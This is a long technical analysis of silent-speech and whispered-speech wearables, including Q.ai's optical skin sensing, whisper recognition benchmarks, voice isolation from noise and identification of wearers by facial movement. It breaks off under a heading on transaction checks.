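Tacit says that thousands of people supplied the "speech data" for its models, over 80,000 hours in all, and that the headphones work for new wearers without any training. The amount is plausible. TechSpot reports that about two dozen workers sit in booths from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. every day, silently mouthing passages from books such as *Dracula*. With 24 booths always full during those hours, they would record 384 hours a day and reach 80,000 in about seven months. The phrase "speech data" doesn't specify how much of the total is silent.

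Measured results are scarce. One early prototype, which needed separate bench equipment, had a word error rate of 25 percent on random sequences from a ten-word vocabulary, according to GeekRadar's *Tacit’s headphones turn mouth movements into text without spoken words* (2026). Random guessing would get about 90 percent wrong, so the radio signal carried information about the words. But if the errors were independent, only 32 percent of four-word sequences would have been entirely correct. Because the sequences were random, the software also couldn't use context to identify words.

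That test dates from late 2023 or early 2024, before Tacit had fitted the sensor into an earcup, so it is a poor guide to the headphones on sale. Thesis9 found no published accuracy figures for the product and no independent review. The first test units are wired and work only in English and only with computers. Tacit's home page, *The world's first headphones with silent speech*, advertises that the headphones "read every word", but this claim will remain unverified until someone outside the company tests the wireless version.

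Subvocal, a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator, is using radar in glasses to track mouth movements, from which software works out the words. Schenck (2026) reports in *These muscle-reading wearables let you use voice input without speaking a word* that the company opened pre-orders in the autumn of 2026 and expects to ship in the first quarter of 2027.

An academic test shows that radar can capture enough information to read silent speech, at least under favourable conditions. *mSilent* (Zeng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports a word error rate of 9.5 percent on 1,000 everyday sentences, with the radar 1.5 metres from the speaker. The dataset had about 21,000 samples, or roughly 21 for each sentence. A network trained on many repetitions of the same sentences can learn to recognize them as wholes, which is easier than transcribing new ones. A radar in front of the speaker also has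 a better view of the mouth than one on a glasses frame, although the one on the frame has the advantage of moving with the head.

### Taking the device off and putting it back on

People take off earbuds and glasses every day, and the sensors never return to exactly the same place. Two tests of EMG neckbands show how much this can affect accuracy. *A Parallel Ultra-Low Power Silent Speech Interface* (2025) describes a textile band with dry electrodes and a vocabulary of eight words. *SilentWear* (2026) describes a similar band with 14 channels and eight commands, which the researchers recorded over several days. They calculated each band's accuracy first with all recording sessions mixed together and then on a session the network had not been trained on.

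| Neckband and type of speech | Sessions mixed | New session |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 band, aloud | 87% | 64% |
| 2025 band, silent | 68% | 54% |
| SilentWear, aloud | 84.8% | 71.1% |
| SilentWear, silent | 77.5% | 59.3% |

Guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time, so both bands still did better than chance in a new session. But SilentWear's error rate on silent commands rose from 22.5 to 40.7 percent, which would make it frustrating to use. In both studies, scores were lowest in the test most like everyday use.

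An optical earpiece would have a similar problem, since its laser spot might land on a different patch of skin each time it is worn, where the same word causes less movement. The neckband figures don't apply directly, though, because changes in skin contact affect electrodes but not light. Q.ai would also have far more data than these small studies. Training on many wearers and fittings should help, as should the short calibration that Q (Cue) describes.

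Reading people the model wasn't trained on is a separate difficulty. Kurotaki and colleagues also trained one model on all three participants, which was 92.1 percent accurate. They describe this as robust generalization, but the training data included recordings from all three. A stricter test would train the model on two people and test it on the third. Accuracy would probably be lower, because faces differ in shape, fat and muscle, and people differ in how strongly they mouth words.

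Walking has received less attention. MuteIt's average accuracy of 91 percent is encouraging because it includes people in motion, but it covers only single words, and one jolt can disturb several words in a sentence. EarCommand has an extra motion sensor that detects what the user is doing and triggers recognition accordingly, which should prevent some errors but will sometimes make the user wait.

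Most tests also give people the words to say. People usually articulate steadily when they read a sentence from a screen, but they pause, restart and mumble when they compose a message. A system that does well on prompted sentences could therefore do worse on messages people compose themselves.

### What an earpiece like Q.ai's could probably do

Recognizing a short list of commands looks achievable. Sonar glasses and earbuds have already recognized dozens of commands with error rates of about 5 to 12 percent. An optical sensor near the mouth should do about as well if the wearer is seated, has calibrated it, and mouths the words clearly. At a 5 percent error rate, a device given 20 commands a day would average one mistake a day, which would be tolerable for skipping a song but not for sending money.

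Free dictation is less certain. The best comparable glasses still got about one word in seven wrong, even with much help from language statistics and the wearer's own recordings in the training data. Q.ai's sensor might do worse because it measures a small area of skin and can barely detect the tongue. Speckle sensing is very sensitive, but it can't detect movements that don't reach the cheek.

The main reason to expect better results is that a company could use much more training data. Liu and colleagues trained mostly on 10.6 hours of silent speech and a similar amount of audible speech. Q (Cue)'s application mentions several thousand hours, and Apple could afford to collect far more. Hour for hour, real recordings helped the Cornell glasses much more than synthetic ones, so a company with hundreds of times as many hours of real recordings could plausibly get the error rate well below 15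 percent. More data would help most with differences between faces and in how the device fits, which small studies can't cover, and much less with words like "down" and "town" that look alike when mouthed.

An early product would therefore make more sense for giving commands and sending short replies that the wearer can check than for replacing a keyboard. If even this proved unreliable, the wearer could whisper, and the earpiece's microphone would pick up the breath noise that distinguishes many of the words that look alike on the skin.

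## Recognizing whispered speech

*Apple Taps Q.ai Tech* (Carey, 2026) reports that when Apple confirmed the purchase of Q.ai, it named understanding whispered speech as one of two uses for the technology. Whispers should be easier to recognize than silent speech because a microphone can record them. Software trained on ordinary voices still has difficulty with them, although some recognizers now handle them well.

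### What a whisper leaves out

In ordinary speech, air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate, about 130 times a second in an adult man (Fukumoto, *SilentVoice*, 2018). In a whisper, the folds stay still, and the air becomes turbulent as it passes through a narrow gap between them, which makes a hiss. The throat and mouth shape this hiss much as they shape a voice, strengthening some frequencies and weakening others, so a listener can still tell a whispered "ee" from a whispered "oo".

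A whisper has no pitch, because nothing vibrates regularly, and it lacks the evenly spaced frequencies that make a voice stand out from random noise. *Leveraging Self-Supervised Models for Automatic Whispered Speech Recognition* (2024) adds that the frequencies strengthened by the vocal tract are usually higher than in ordinary speech, so even the vowels differ from those a recognizer has learned.

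The difference between "d" and "t" mostly disappears too, since it depends mainly on when the vocal folds start to vibrate. In a whisper they never do, and the puff of breath after a "t" runs into a vowel that is also breath. Weaker cues remain, such as a stronger burst of air for "t". Fukumoto lists "k" and "g", "s" and "z", and "p" and "b" as pairs that become hard to tell apart for the same reason.

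Whispers are also much quieter. *DualVoice* (2022) puts conversation at about 60 decibels and whispers at 30 to 40. A sound 20 decibels quieter has one hundredth of the power, so background noise masks a whisper far more easily.

### How much worse recognizers do

In the autumn of 2026, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues tested eleven speech recognizers in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, using studio recordings of 107 people reading the same passage normally and in a whisper. The table gives word error rates for seven of the recognizers, including OpenAI's Whisper, which is a general-purpose recognizer despite its name.

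| Recognizer | Ordinary speech | Whispered speech |
|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI GPT-Live-Transcribe | 1.3% | 2.1% |
| Deepgram Nova-3 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 1.2% | 8.1% |
| OpenAI Whisper Large V3 | 1.5% | 11.5% |
| Zoom Scribe | 0.9% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.1% | 32.0% |

Zoom and Gemini were equally accurate on ordinary speech, but Zoom made more than twenty times as many errors on whispers. Nearly all of Zoom's errors were missing words, and they were unevenly spread among speakers. Zoom's error rate on whispers was at least 20 percent for 45 of the 107 speakers, while Gemini's was below 20 percent for all of them.

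Words often go missing because of a voice activity detector, a small program that decides whether a sound contains speech. If the detector discards sounds it classifies as non-speech, it may discard whispers, which resemble background noise. Mansoor and colleagues ran a second installation of OpenAI's Whisper behind such a detector, and its error rate on whispered speech was 42.9 percent. In a separate test on 16 messages whispered by one person, they relaxed the speech detection setting in their installation of Qwen3-ASR, and the share of missing words fell from 32.2 to 5.7 percent without any new sensor.

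The best scores in the table are probably better than daily use would produce, because the passage is well known and the studio was soundproofed. On the 16 whispered messages, which the researchers wrote, Gemini got 5.0 percent of words wrong and GPT-Live-Transcribe got 8.8 percent wrong. In both rates, "seven" in place of "7" counted as an error.

Making a recognizer more sensitive to whispers can also make it write text when nobody is speaking. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Xu, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba played recognizers 1,000 clips of noise with no recognizable speech. Three strong systems produced text for 25 to 29 percent of the clips. An earpiece with this problem, worn all day, would regularly produce messages that nobody spoke.

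The team's own system did so for only 4.5 percent. It includes a small network that predicts the pitch of the sound. The recognizer treats moments with a large prediction error as unreliable and gives them less weight. The network also estimates the recording's overall quality, and this estimate improved recognition more than the moment-by-moment weighting did.

### Training on whispers, or turning them into voices

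The most direct way to improve recognition of whispered speech is to train on real whispers. For *AISHELL6-whisper*, Li, Su and colleagues (2025) recorded 167 people reading Mandarin aloud and in a whisper, about 30 hours of each. Before extra training, OpenAI's Whisper got 3.95 percent of characters wrong in ordinary speech and 18.93 percent in whispers. Mandarin uses pitch to distinguish words, which may explain part of the gap.

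Training on the new recordings reduced the error rate on whispered speech to 6.69 percent. The researchers then trained the system on each whispered sentence together with its spoken version and added a small component that adjusts the whispered signal, which lowered the rate to 4.34 percent. The error rate on ordinary speech also fell, to 1.14 percent.

Artificial whispers cost less to produce. A crude method removes the low frequencies from an ordinary recording and adds white noise. A more careful one removes the vibration of the vocal folds and reshapes the remaining sound. But the results often don't sound much like whispers. In *WhispSynth* (2026), twenty listeners rated how much the output of various methods sounded like whispering, on a type of scale that normally runs from 1 to 5. A general voice-conversion program scored 2.18 and a strong speech synthesizer 3.40. Li and colleagues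 warn that artificial whispers may confuse a recognizer. A company that already pays people to mouth sentences could also ask them to whisper some.

Other researchers convert whispers into normal-sounding speech. *WESPER* (2023) describes a system that learns to do this from separate collections of whispered and normal speech, without matching sentences or transcripts. This could make whispers easier to hear on a phone call, but it appears to be an unnecessary step for producing text. In *WhisperVC*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) converted whispers from the AISHELL6 collection, and a recognizer then got 16.93 percent of characters wrong. Li and colleagues had reached an error rate of 4.34 percent on whispers from the same collection without converting them. The recognizers differed, but the gap is large enough to suggest that conversion loses some words.

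### Microphones close to the mouth

A microphone near the lips picks up a whisper more strongly, but breath from sounds like "p" and "f" hits it and drowns out the speech. Fukumoto, at Microsoft, addressed this problem with SilentVoice, a device whose user speaks while breathing in. The air flows away from the microphone, so the microphone can sit 2 millimetres from the lips.

Five people used SilentVoice to speak a list of 85 phone commands and short phrases such as days and months. After the recognizer had adapted to about six minutes of a person's own recordings, it got 1.8 percent of words wrong. When it had adapted only to the other four people, the rate was 7.0 percent. The two people who tried free dictation had higher error rates, 10.2 and 24.1 percent, even after about half an hour of recordings each. In one transcript, "here we go" became "your eagle". Users need about 15 minutes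 to learn the technique, and their lungs can fill up before they finish a long sentence.

WhisperMask (2024), developed by Hirotaka Hiraki and colleagues in Japan, has a large, flat microphone inside a face mask (Fukumoto, *Whisphone*, 2025). In tests with 30 to 60 decibels of background noise, noise-removal software lowered two other microphones' recognition rates for whispers by about 20 percent. WhisperMask outperformed both by a wide margin without such software. Hiraki and Rekimoto later adapted the idea into a detachable clip that measures vibrations of the mask's surface (*MaskClip*, 2025). Both devices suit hospitals and cleanrooms, where people already wear masks.

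Glasses are a more practical place for everyday use. *NasoVoce* (Rekimoto, Nishimura and Yang, 2026) puts a microphone and a vibration sensor in a nose pad. The vibration sensor touches the skin and picks up little room noise, but a whisper shakes the nose only weakly. Using both signals consistently recognized whispers better than using the vibration sensor alone, though accuracy still fell considerably in noise.

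The same researchers recorded whispers on a train with Apple's AirPods Pro 2, using Voice Isolation, a feature that suppresses sounds other than the wearer's voice. The feature worked well for ordinary speech but removed whispers almost completely. The comparison was informal, but it shows a problem Apple would have to solve before its earbuds could take whispered requests in places like trains.

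### Who can hear a whisper

Fukumoto also asked seven people to say a sentence as quietly as they could and measured the loudest moments from 30 centimetres away. Background noise in the room was 34 decibels. A soft voice reached 52.5 decibels, a soft whisper 47.4 and SilentVoice 38.2. So whispering softly was only about 5 decibels quieter than speaking softly.

In open air, sound loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. For the soft whisper, this gives:

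at 60 centimetres: 47.4 − 6 = 41.4 decibels

at 1.2 metres: 47.4 − 12 = 35.4 decibels

Someone in the next seat would probably hear the whisper and might catch some of the words. Across a table, it would be barely audible over the background noise of that quiet room.

People can whisper more faintly than this. Hiraki and Rekimoto (2025) describe SilentWhisper, a system for whispers that nobody can hear from more than 30 centimetres away. With a headset microphone, it recognized 97.7 percent of words.

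| Way of speaking | Who can hear it in a quiet room | Can a microphone record it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech | Anyone in the room | Yes, even from some distance |
| Soft whisper | A person in the next seat | Yes, best near the mouth |
| Very faint whisper | Nobody beyond about 30 centimetres | Yes, close to the mouth |
| Silent speech | Nobody | No |

The boundary between the last two rows depends partly on the equipment. A closer microphone might pick up the faint breath of Q (Cue)'s "speaking soundlessly" as a whisper.

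### Using light and sound together

Q (Cue)'s long specification describes a device that captures the light reflected from the face and the sounds the wearer makes, and uses both to work out the words. The two signals should complement each other.

The microphone picks up differences between sounds that barely move the skin of the cheek. Whispered "t" and "k" release bursts of air that sound different, but the tongue movements behind them may produce similar readings from a skin sensor. The hiss of a whisper also differs between vowels and between "s" and "sh". The optical sensor detects movement even when noise covers the whisper. For example, it should detect the lips closing for the "m" in "map", which helps to rule out "nap" when a passing bus drowns out the sound. Whispering lacks the vocal cord vibration that distinguishes "down" from "town", and neither sensor can recover it, so the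 software would still need context to tell such pairs apart.

Experiments with video of the lips suggest how much a second signal can add. In a quiet studio, adding video to Li and colleagues' system reduced the whispered error rate only from 4.34 to 4.13 percent. *WhisperVC-AV* (Yin, Liu and Li, 2026) tested converted whispers in noise. Video reduced the character error rate from 30.92 to 28.88 percent when the noise was as strong as the whisper, but by only 0.3 percentage points when the noise was much weaker. Giving the system video of the same person saying something else raised the error rate to 31.78 percent, so the movements themselves were helping.

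That gain is modest, and it came from a clear view of the whole mouth, which a cheek sensor doesn't have. Combining signals can even make recognition worse. In the loudest noise, Rekimoto and colleagues got better recognition from their vibration sensor alone than from both sensors together. A device would need to continually adjust how much it relies on each signal, giving less weight to the microphone on a train and to the optical sensor while the wearer is chewing.

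The specification also describes using sound to decide what to do with the words. In one version, the processor waits for a set time after it detects speech movements. If no voice follows, it treats the words as silent speech and can, for example, save them as private notes. The specification lists whispering as a sign that the wearer is in a private situation. Both ideas depend on detecting whispers reliably, which many of today's voice detectors fail to do.

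Whispering might also make calibration easier. Q (Cue)'s calibration uses words that the wearer says aloud, when the voice also shakes the skin. A whisper lacks this vibration, so skin recordings of whispering should more closely resemble those of silent speech, and a good recognizer can still identify the whispered words from the sound. People may also move their mouths differently when they whisper, so only a direct comparison could show how much this would help.

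### Could whispering be enough?

Whispering would probably be enough for many everyday requests. Someone setting an alarm beside a sleeping partner or dictating a message in a quiet office needs to avoid disturbing others, but doesn't need to be silent. *WESPER* notes that Amazon's Alexa already has a mode in which it answers a whisper with a whisper. The best recognizers also have a lower error rate on whispers than the 14.9 percent the Cornell sonar glasses had on silent sentences, although the tests used different people and sentences. Microphones are cheap, and every pair of earbuds already has them.

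Earbuds have the weakness of sitting far from the mouth. If an earbud's microphone is 12 centimetres from the mouth and a train produces 70 decibels of noise, then by the same distance rule, Fukumoto's soft whisper would reach the microphone at about 55 decibels, 15 decibels below the noise. A headset microphone 2 centimetres from the lips would receive the whisper at about 71 decibels, roughly as loud as the noise. When whisper and noise were about equally loud, Yin and colleagues' system got more than a quarter of characters wrong, even with the help of video.

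Rekimoto and colleagues point out that people have less need to whisper in loud places, since they can speak normally without disturbing anyone. But speaking normally doesn't work for private information such as a bank card number, because a voice loud enough for the microphone may also be loud enough for people nearby to hear. Whispering takes more physical effort than speaking, and Fukumoto cites research suggesting that doing it for long periods might harm the vocal folds.

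An optical sensor would therefore be most useful when the wearer must make no sound or when noise covers a whisper. It might also improve whispered input by detecting when the wearer's mouth is moving. A speech detector could then keep faint sounds that it would otherwise discard, and ignore similar sounds when the mouth is still. Detecting that the wearer is speaking is much easier than reading words from the cheek, so whispered requests could be a realistic first use for Q.ai's technology.

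## Separating the wearer's voice from noise

Apple's other stated use for Q.ai's work was enhancing audio in challenging environments. Here the wearer speaks aloud, so the device only needs enough information from the face to tell the wearer's voice from the other sounds its microphone picks up. It doesn't have to read words from the skin.

### Why a microphone has trouble with other voices

A microphone combines all the sounds that reach it. Software can often remove the hum of a fan, because a steady hum is very unlike speech. But another person's voice has the same kinds of vowels, consonants and pauses as the wearer's, so the software has no sure way to select the right voice.

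Loudness is one clue to whether a voice is the wearer's. Suppose an earbud's microphone is 12 centimetres from the wearer's mouth and 60 centimetres from a neighbour's. If both people speak equally loudly, the wearer's voice arrives about 14 decibels stronger. That margin shrinks if the neighbour shouts or the wearer speaks softly to avoid being overheard.

Direction can also help separate the wearer's voice from other sounds. ClearBuds, a system from the University of Washington, uses a pair of earbuds as two synchronized microphones and runs a neural network on a phone to isolate the wearer's voice. The wearer's mouth is about equally far from both ears, so the voice reaches both earbuds almost together. A voice from the side reaches one earbud up to about 0.6 milliseconds earlier. ClearBuds keeps its earbuds synchronized to within 0.064 milliseconds, precise enough to measure that difference.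 But people usually stand directly in front of the wearer to talk, so their voices also reach both earbuds almost together.

Software can also learn what a particular voice sounds like. Target Speech Hearing, another University of Washington system, lets someone wearing headphones look at a speaker for three to five seconds and then hear only that speaker. An earbud could similarly store its owner's voice, though this would help less if someone who sounds like the owner were talking nearby.

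These methods need no laser, so Q.ai's sensor would have to improve on them, not just on a bare microphone. It is most likely to do so in heavy noise. *DBMIF* (2026), a paper on combining two kinds of sensor, reports that conventional speech enhancement gets sharply worse when noise overwhelms the microphone. US Patent Application No 10/667,207, an older filing, states that software has trouble detecting speech from a microphone when the background noise changes quickly.

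### Does the face respond only to its owner?

A neighbour's speech doesn't move the wearer's jaw, so a sensor on the wearer's cheek removes much of the guesswork about who is speaking. Embedded Computing Design's *Delivering more natural, personalized, and secure voice control for today's connected world*, an industry article about laser skin sensors, claims that facial skin vibrates only during speech, even in noisy surroundings.

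Sounds from the surroundings can make the wearer's skin vibrate. *Audio system that uses an optical microphone*, a Facebook patent application, describes measuring these sounds by shining a laser on the skin. The vibrations are tiny compared with the movements of a talking mouth, so they probably wouldn't confuse a device that only needs to detect when the wearer is speaking. They could cause more trouble for one that tries to recover the voice from the skin.

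The wearer's face also moves during chewing and smiling, so the device needs to check the movement against the sound.

### Using the face to time the speech

Patent Leaderboard lists US 12,205,595 under the title "Wearable for suppressing sound other than a wearer's voice". Q (Cue) applied for this patent in November 2023 and received it in January 2025. According to the abstract on Justia, the device works in four steps:

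1. It shines coherent light on the face and works out from the reflections when the wearer is speaking.
2. It receives sound from at least one microphone.
3. It matches the two signals to find the portions of the recording that contain the wearer's words.
4. It outputs those portions and omits the others.

The matching step is necessary because the lips may begin to move a few tenths of a second before any sound. Q (Cue)'s long specification suggests pairing bursts of energy in the recording with skin movements, or having a neural network learn the relationship. It also allows the microphone to be in a phone, in which case the device would have to correct for any delay between the two signals.

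The specification adds that the device could switch the microphone on when it detects from skin movements that the wearer is about to speak, and off during pauses. This would save power and reduce how much the device records of other people's conversations. In one example, the device detects a five-second pause and then switches the microphone off for three seconds. If the wearer started speaking again during those three seconds, the first words would be lost unless a new movement switched the microphone back on.

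Another option is to remove the wearer's "non-verbal interjections". This makes sense for a cough, but an "mm-hm" can mean yes, and elsewhere the specification treats "mmm-hmmm" as communication. The wearer could also choose to let another person's voice through, which would be useful when two people share a call.

### What timing can and cannot remove

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the strength of the voice with that of everything else. In decibels, it is:

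signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀(voice energy ÷ noise energy)

Suppose a ten-second recording contains four seconds of speech, and a steady noise as loud as the voice lasts throughout. Counting one unit of energy per second for each, the recording has 4 units of voice and 10 of noise:

before: 10 × log₁₀(4 ÷ 10) ≈ −4 decibels

If the device removes the six seconds without speech, 4 units of noise remain:

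after: 10 × log₁₀(4 ÷ 4) = 0 decibels

The signal-to-noise ratio for the whole recording has improved by 4 decibels, but the words are no clearer, because the voice and the noise are still equally strong during the four seconds of speech. A listener would hear the same noisy words with silence between them.

Even this result depends on perfect timing. If the four seconds of speech consist of two phrases, and the device starts 0.3 seconds early and stops 0.2 seconds late for each, it lets through five seconds of noise. The ratio is then about −1 decibel. A little extra noise is better than cutting more tightly, which would risk losing a soft consonant at the start or end of a phrase.

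Timing separates voices much better when people take turns. If a colleague speaks only while the wearer is silent, the device can remove the colleague's voice completely, so a speech recognizer won't add the colleague's words to the wearer's message. If the colleague talks over the wearer, the device lets both voices through.

### Removing noise during the words

Earlier inventors used pauses in speech to learn about the noise. Burnett and Breitfeller (2015), in *Voice activity detector (VAD)--based multiple-microphone acoustic noise suppression*, describe a system that detects the wearer's voice from vibrations of body tissue. While the wearer is silent, the system calculates how the noise at one microphone relates to the noise at another. It can then use one microphone to predict the noise at the other and subtract it, even during speech. This works best if the noise keeps coming from the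 same place, and a person walking past would disrupt it.

A device can also measure how strong the noise is at each frequency. *Own-Voice Suppression in Wearables* (Donley and Tourbabin, 2026) describes a headset that calculates separate statistics for the parts of a recording with the user's voice and the parts without it. The headset is meant to suppress the user's voice, but the same measurements could help to keep it.

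If a frequency band has a power of 4 while the wearer is silent and 10 while the wearer speaks, the voice probably accounts for 6 of those 10 units. A standard filter therefore multiplies the sound in that band by 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. It multiplies a band that contains only noise by zero. This reduces noise while the wearer speaks, but it weakens the voice wherever the two overlap. The filter also relies on the noise staying the same, but another person's speech keeps changing.

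To separate two people who talk at once, a network has to use more than the timing of the facial signal. It can divide the sound into pieces, each covering a short moment and a narrow frequency band, and estimate how much of each piece belongs to the wearer. If the wearer's lips are closed for the "m" in "map", a strong "s" at that moment must come from someone else. The network turns down the piece containing the "s" and leaves the low hum of the "m" alone. Since one of the two voices usually dominates each piece, this method can separate them fairly well.

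Q (Cue)'s specification allows for this. It mentions an "audio-visual fusion network" and includes frequencies and harmonics among the "portions" of sound that the device may select. But it describes separating overlapping sounds only briefly, and its main method is still to select passages by their timing.

Others had used sensors other than microphones to detect the wearer's speech before Q (Cue) did. *User voice control system*, a patent by Boeen, Vevstad and colleagues (2023), covers a wearable audio device that changes the sound it plays when a "non-acoustic sensor" detects that the user is speaking. Apple's patent application for a laser skin sensor describes using it to check that a spoken command came from the wearer. The claims for an older noise-removal system list a laser vibration detector among the possible sensors. Q (Cue) added the use of coherent light to time speech from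 small movements of the facial skin.

### How much a second sensor has helped

Some of the clearest measurements come from bone conduction, in which a small motion sensor picks up the vibrations that the wearer's voice sends through the skull. In *Bone-conduction Guided Multimodal Speech Enhancement with Conditional Diffusion Models*, Khanagha, Lay and Gerkmann (2026) used recordings of 100 Chinese speakers, reserved eight for testing, and added background noise to the microphone signal. The table shows the average intelligibility score, which a program calculates by comparing the processed speech with the clean original. Higher is better, and a perfect match scores 1.

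| Signal-to-noise ratio | Unprocessed | Network with microphone only | Network with microphone and bone sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 decibels | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| −5 decibels | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0 decibels | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 5 decibels | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 15 decibels | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The comparison is fair because the two networks are about the same size and share a basic design. At −10 decibels, where the noise has ten times the power of the voice, the second sensor more than doubled the score. When the noise was as strong as the voice, it added only 0.08, and at 15 decibels it added nothing. A device could therefore switch off its extra sensor in a quiet room to save battery power.

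The bone sensor alone scored 0.58. It resists noise but misses much of the voice, because bone vibrations lie mostly below 800 hertz, according to research reviewed by Rekimoto and colleagues. The microphone has to supply much higher sounds, such as the hiss of an "s". Two decades earlier, in *Speech Enhancement Using Non-Acoustic Sensors*, Hu, Kamath and Anderson combined a skin-vibration sensor with an electromagnetic one that tracked movement at the vocal folds. Both sensors also resisted noise but captured speech incompletely. The combined system made speech significantly more intelligible in heavy noise.

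Combining signals badly can make a recording worse. At 15 decibels, two older systems that Khanagha and colleagues tested scored 0.83 and 0.84, below the 0.87 of the unprocessed recording. One of them relied too heavily on the bone signal even though the microphone recording was already good. Rekimoto and colleagues cite a warning that even tiny mismatches between the two signals can sharply reduce the benefit. An earpiece that slips could cause such mismatches.

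The new system is also slow. To produce the scores in the table, it refined each piece of sound in 60 steps and ran its network twice per step, or 120 times. A phone call would need a much faster version.

Q.ai's sensor would probably not match these gains. A bone sensor records part of the voice itself, whereas a camera taking 100 to 200 images a second would mostly capture lip and jaw movements. Its signal is therefore more like a video of the mouth, which gave Yin and colleagues only a modest improvement with noisy whispers. Q.ai's sensor could still be valuable when several people talk at once, because it shows which sounds fit the wearer's movements.

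Faster laser sensors can record more of the voice. VocalZoom, an earlier Israeli start-up, aimed one at the skin of the face and claimed that it could raise the ratio of voice to noise from −10 to 20 decibels, according to eeNews Europe's *Israeli startup picks up clean sound optically*. That is a thousandfold increase. A higher ratio doesn't guarantee that the words are complete or much easier to understand, because a filter can also raise it by discarding noisy parts of the voice.

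In another experiment, Lin and colleagues pointed a laser at a medical mask on an artificial head that played speech. AIP reports that the laser performed significantly better than two microphones at large distances and in loud noise. The result supports the basic idea, but the test was easier than real use because a wearer also chews, turns and walks, and a cheek vibrates less freely than a mask.

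### Rebuilding the voice from words

The most thorough way to remove noise is to replace the recording with synthetic speech, so that none of the original noise reaches the listener. The device would work out the words from the wearer's face and the recorded sound, then speak them in a synthetic copy of the wearer's voice. Q (Cue)'s specification includes this option, as well as options to use someone else's voice or speak in another language.

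It also describes replacing only the missing speech. In its example, a loud crash covers the word "name" while the wearer says "Hello, my name is John Doe". The processor has clear sound for the rest of the sentence and can recover "name" from the skin's movements, with help from a language model. This is an easy case, since almost anyone could guess the missing word. A language model would help much less if the crash covered "John".

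A synthetic voice can hide decoding errors because it pronounces a wrong word as clearly as a right one. If the wearer says "fifteen" and the device decodes "fifty", the listener hears "fifty" clearly and has no reason to ask again. In a noisy recording, the listener would at least know that the number was hard to hear. Q (Cue)'s blended words would preserve some of the uncertainty but probably be hard to understand.

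Some enhancement networks pose a milder form of this risk even though they never produce a transcript. Khanagha and colleagues' system is generative: it creates plausible clean speech guided by the noisy recording. In very heavy noise, that speech may differ from what the person said. An intelligibility score averaged over thousands of recordings wouldn't measure how often the system dropped a word such as "not".

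A synthetic voice can also lose laughter, hesitation and tone, which often show whether a speaker is joking or unsure. So for an ordinary call, it would make more sense to keep the recorded voice wherever it is intelligible and rebuild only short gaps. The device could mark each rebuilt word with a faint beep for the listener, or show the wearer a transcript, so that one of them could catch a mistake.

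## Identifying the wearer and measuring the body

A device can separate the wearer's voice from a neighbour's by detecting only whether the wearer is speaking. Q (Cue)'s patents also describe using the same light to identify the wearer, measure their pulse and breathing rate, and look for signs of illness.

### How movement could identify a person

When two people mouth "map", both close their lips, but their cheeks move a little differently. Q (Cue)'s long specification attributes such differences to variation in people's muscles, muscle fibres, skin, fat, hair and blood vessels. People also differ in how strongly and in what order they use their muscles. The specification compares the resulting pattern to a fingerprint.

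Identifying a wearer, regardless of the words spoken, depends on the differences between people that a word recognizer has to ignore to read someone new. A fixed passphrase makes identification easier because the device can compare two recordings of the same words. Recognizing people from whatever they say is harder, since the movements for "map" and "tea" on one person's cheek may differ more than the movements for "map" on two people's cheeks.

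*Something in the way they move* (Lander and Bennetts, 2025) reviews evidence that characteristic movements of the face, voice and body help people recognize those they know. RNZ's *How we move, gesture and use facial expressions could be as unique* describes a 2005 study in which participants could identify people fairly well from a few points of light moving with each person's body. However, the article's author, a researcher who reviewed this evidence, considers movement less stable and less specific than fingerprints. Tiredness or a dentist's injection can change how a mouth moves, but neither changes a fingerprint.

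Other teams have built identification systems that use facial movement. The paper *Behaviors Speak More* describes mmFaceID, a radar system that recognizes people by how their faces move as they read words. *BioFace-3D*, a technology listing from the University of Tennessee's research foundation, describes a single earpiece that tracks 53 points on the face and authenticates its wearer. Both suggest that one sensor could track facial movement and identify the person at the same time.

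### Checking one person or searching among many

The specification covers both verification and identification. In verification, a device checks one claimed identity, for example that the person wearing Anna's earpiece is Anna. In identification, it compares the wearer with everyone in a database. The specification also describes placing a person in a group, such as speakers of one dialect, without working out who they are.

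US patent 12,216,749, "Using facial skin micromovements to identify a user", was granted in February 2025, according to Trea. In the method the specification describes, the device lights the face, measures the skin's movements and searches its memory for a match. Depending on whether it finds one, it might, for example, unlock a phone or leave it locked. If someone silently asks "what is my mom's birthday?", the same movements could supply both the question and the identity needed to answer it.

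According to the specification, the chance of misidentifying someone "may be" less than one in 10,000, one in 100,000 or one in a million. These are targets rather than test results, and what they mean depends on how many people are in the database. Suppose the device wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons, and the errors are independent. If it compares a stranger with N stored people, the chance of at least one false match is:

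1 − 0.9999ᴺ

That is about 0.04 percent for a family of four and 63 percent for a bank with 10,000 customers. A sensor that works well for choosing a family member's settings could therefore be useless for finding one customer among thousands. Verification avoids this problem because it needs only one comparison.

A system makes a false acceptance when it lets the wrong person in and a false rejection when it turns the right person away. Requiring a closer match reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, so a single accuracy figure can be misleading.

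BYU News' *New BYU algorithm making ID verification more secure by tracking facial movements* describes a system that requires both the right face and a particular facial movement, so that a thief can't unlock a phone with a photograph or by holding it up to its sleeping owner. The system's developers at Brigham Young University recorded 8,000 clips of 50 people blinking, smiling and raising their eyebrows. Gizmodo reports that the system identified the movements with more than 90 percent accuracy. That figure measures how well the system recognized which movement someone made, not how often it accepted the wrong person.

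Proving a very low false acceptance rate takes a large test. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no errors in n independent attempts can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3 ÷ n. To support a rate of one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 attempts by the wrong person, all of them failing. Fifty people can each try to pass as the other 49, which gives only 2,450 combinations.

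The test should also include refitting the earpiece. In one version, the device records the wearer's pattern on first use and later compares it with a new one, for instance by adding up the squared differences between two images. If these were raw speckle images, a one-millimetre shift in the earpiece could stop the device from recognising its owner. Comparing movements over time would be less sensitive to such shifts, but a different patch of skin can also move differently.

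### Checking again during a transaction

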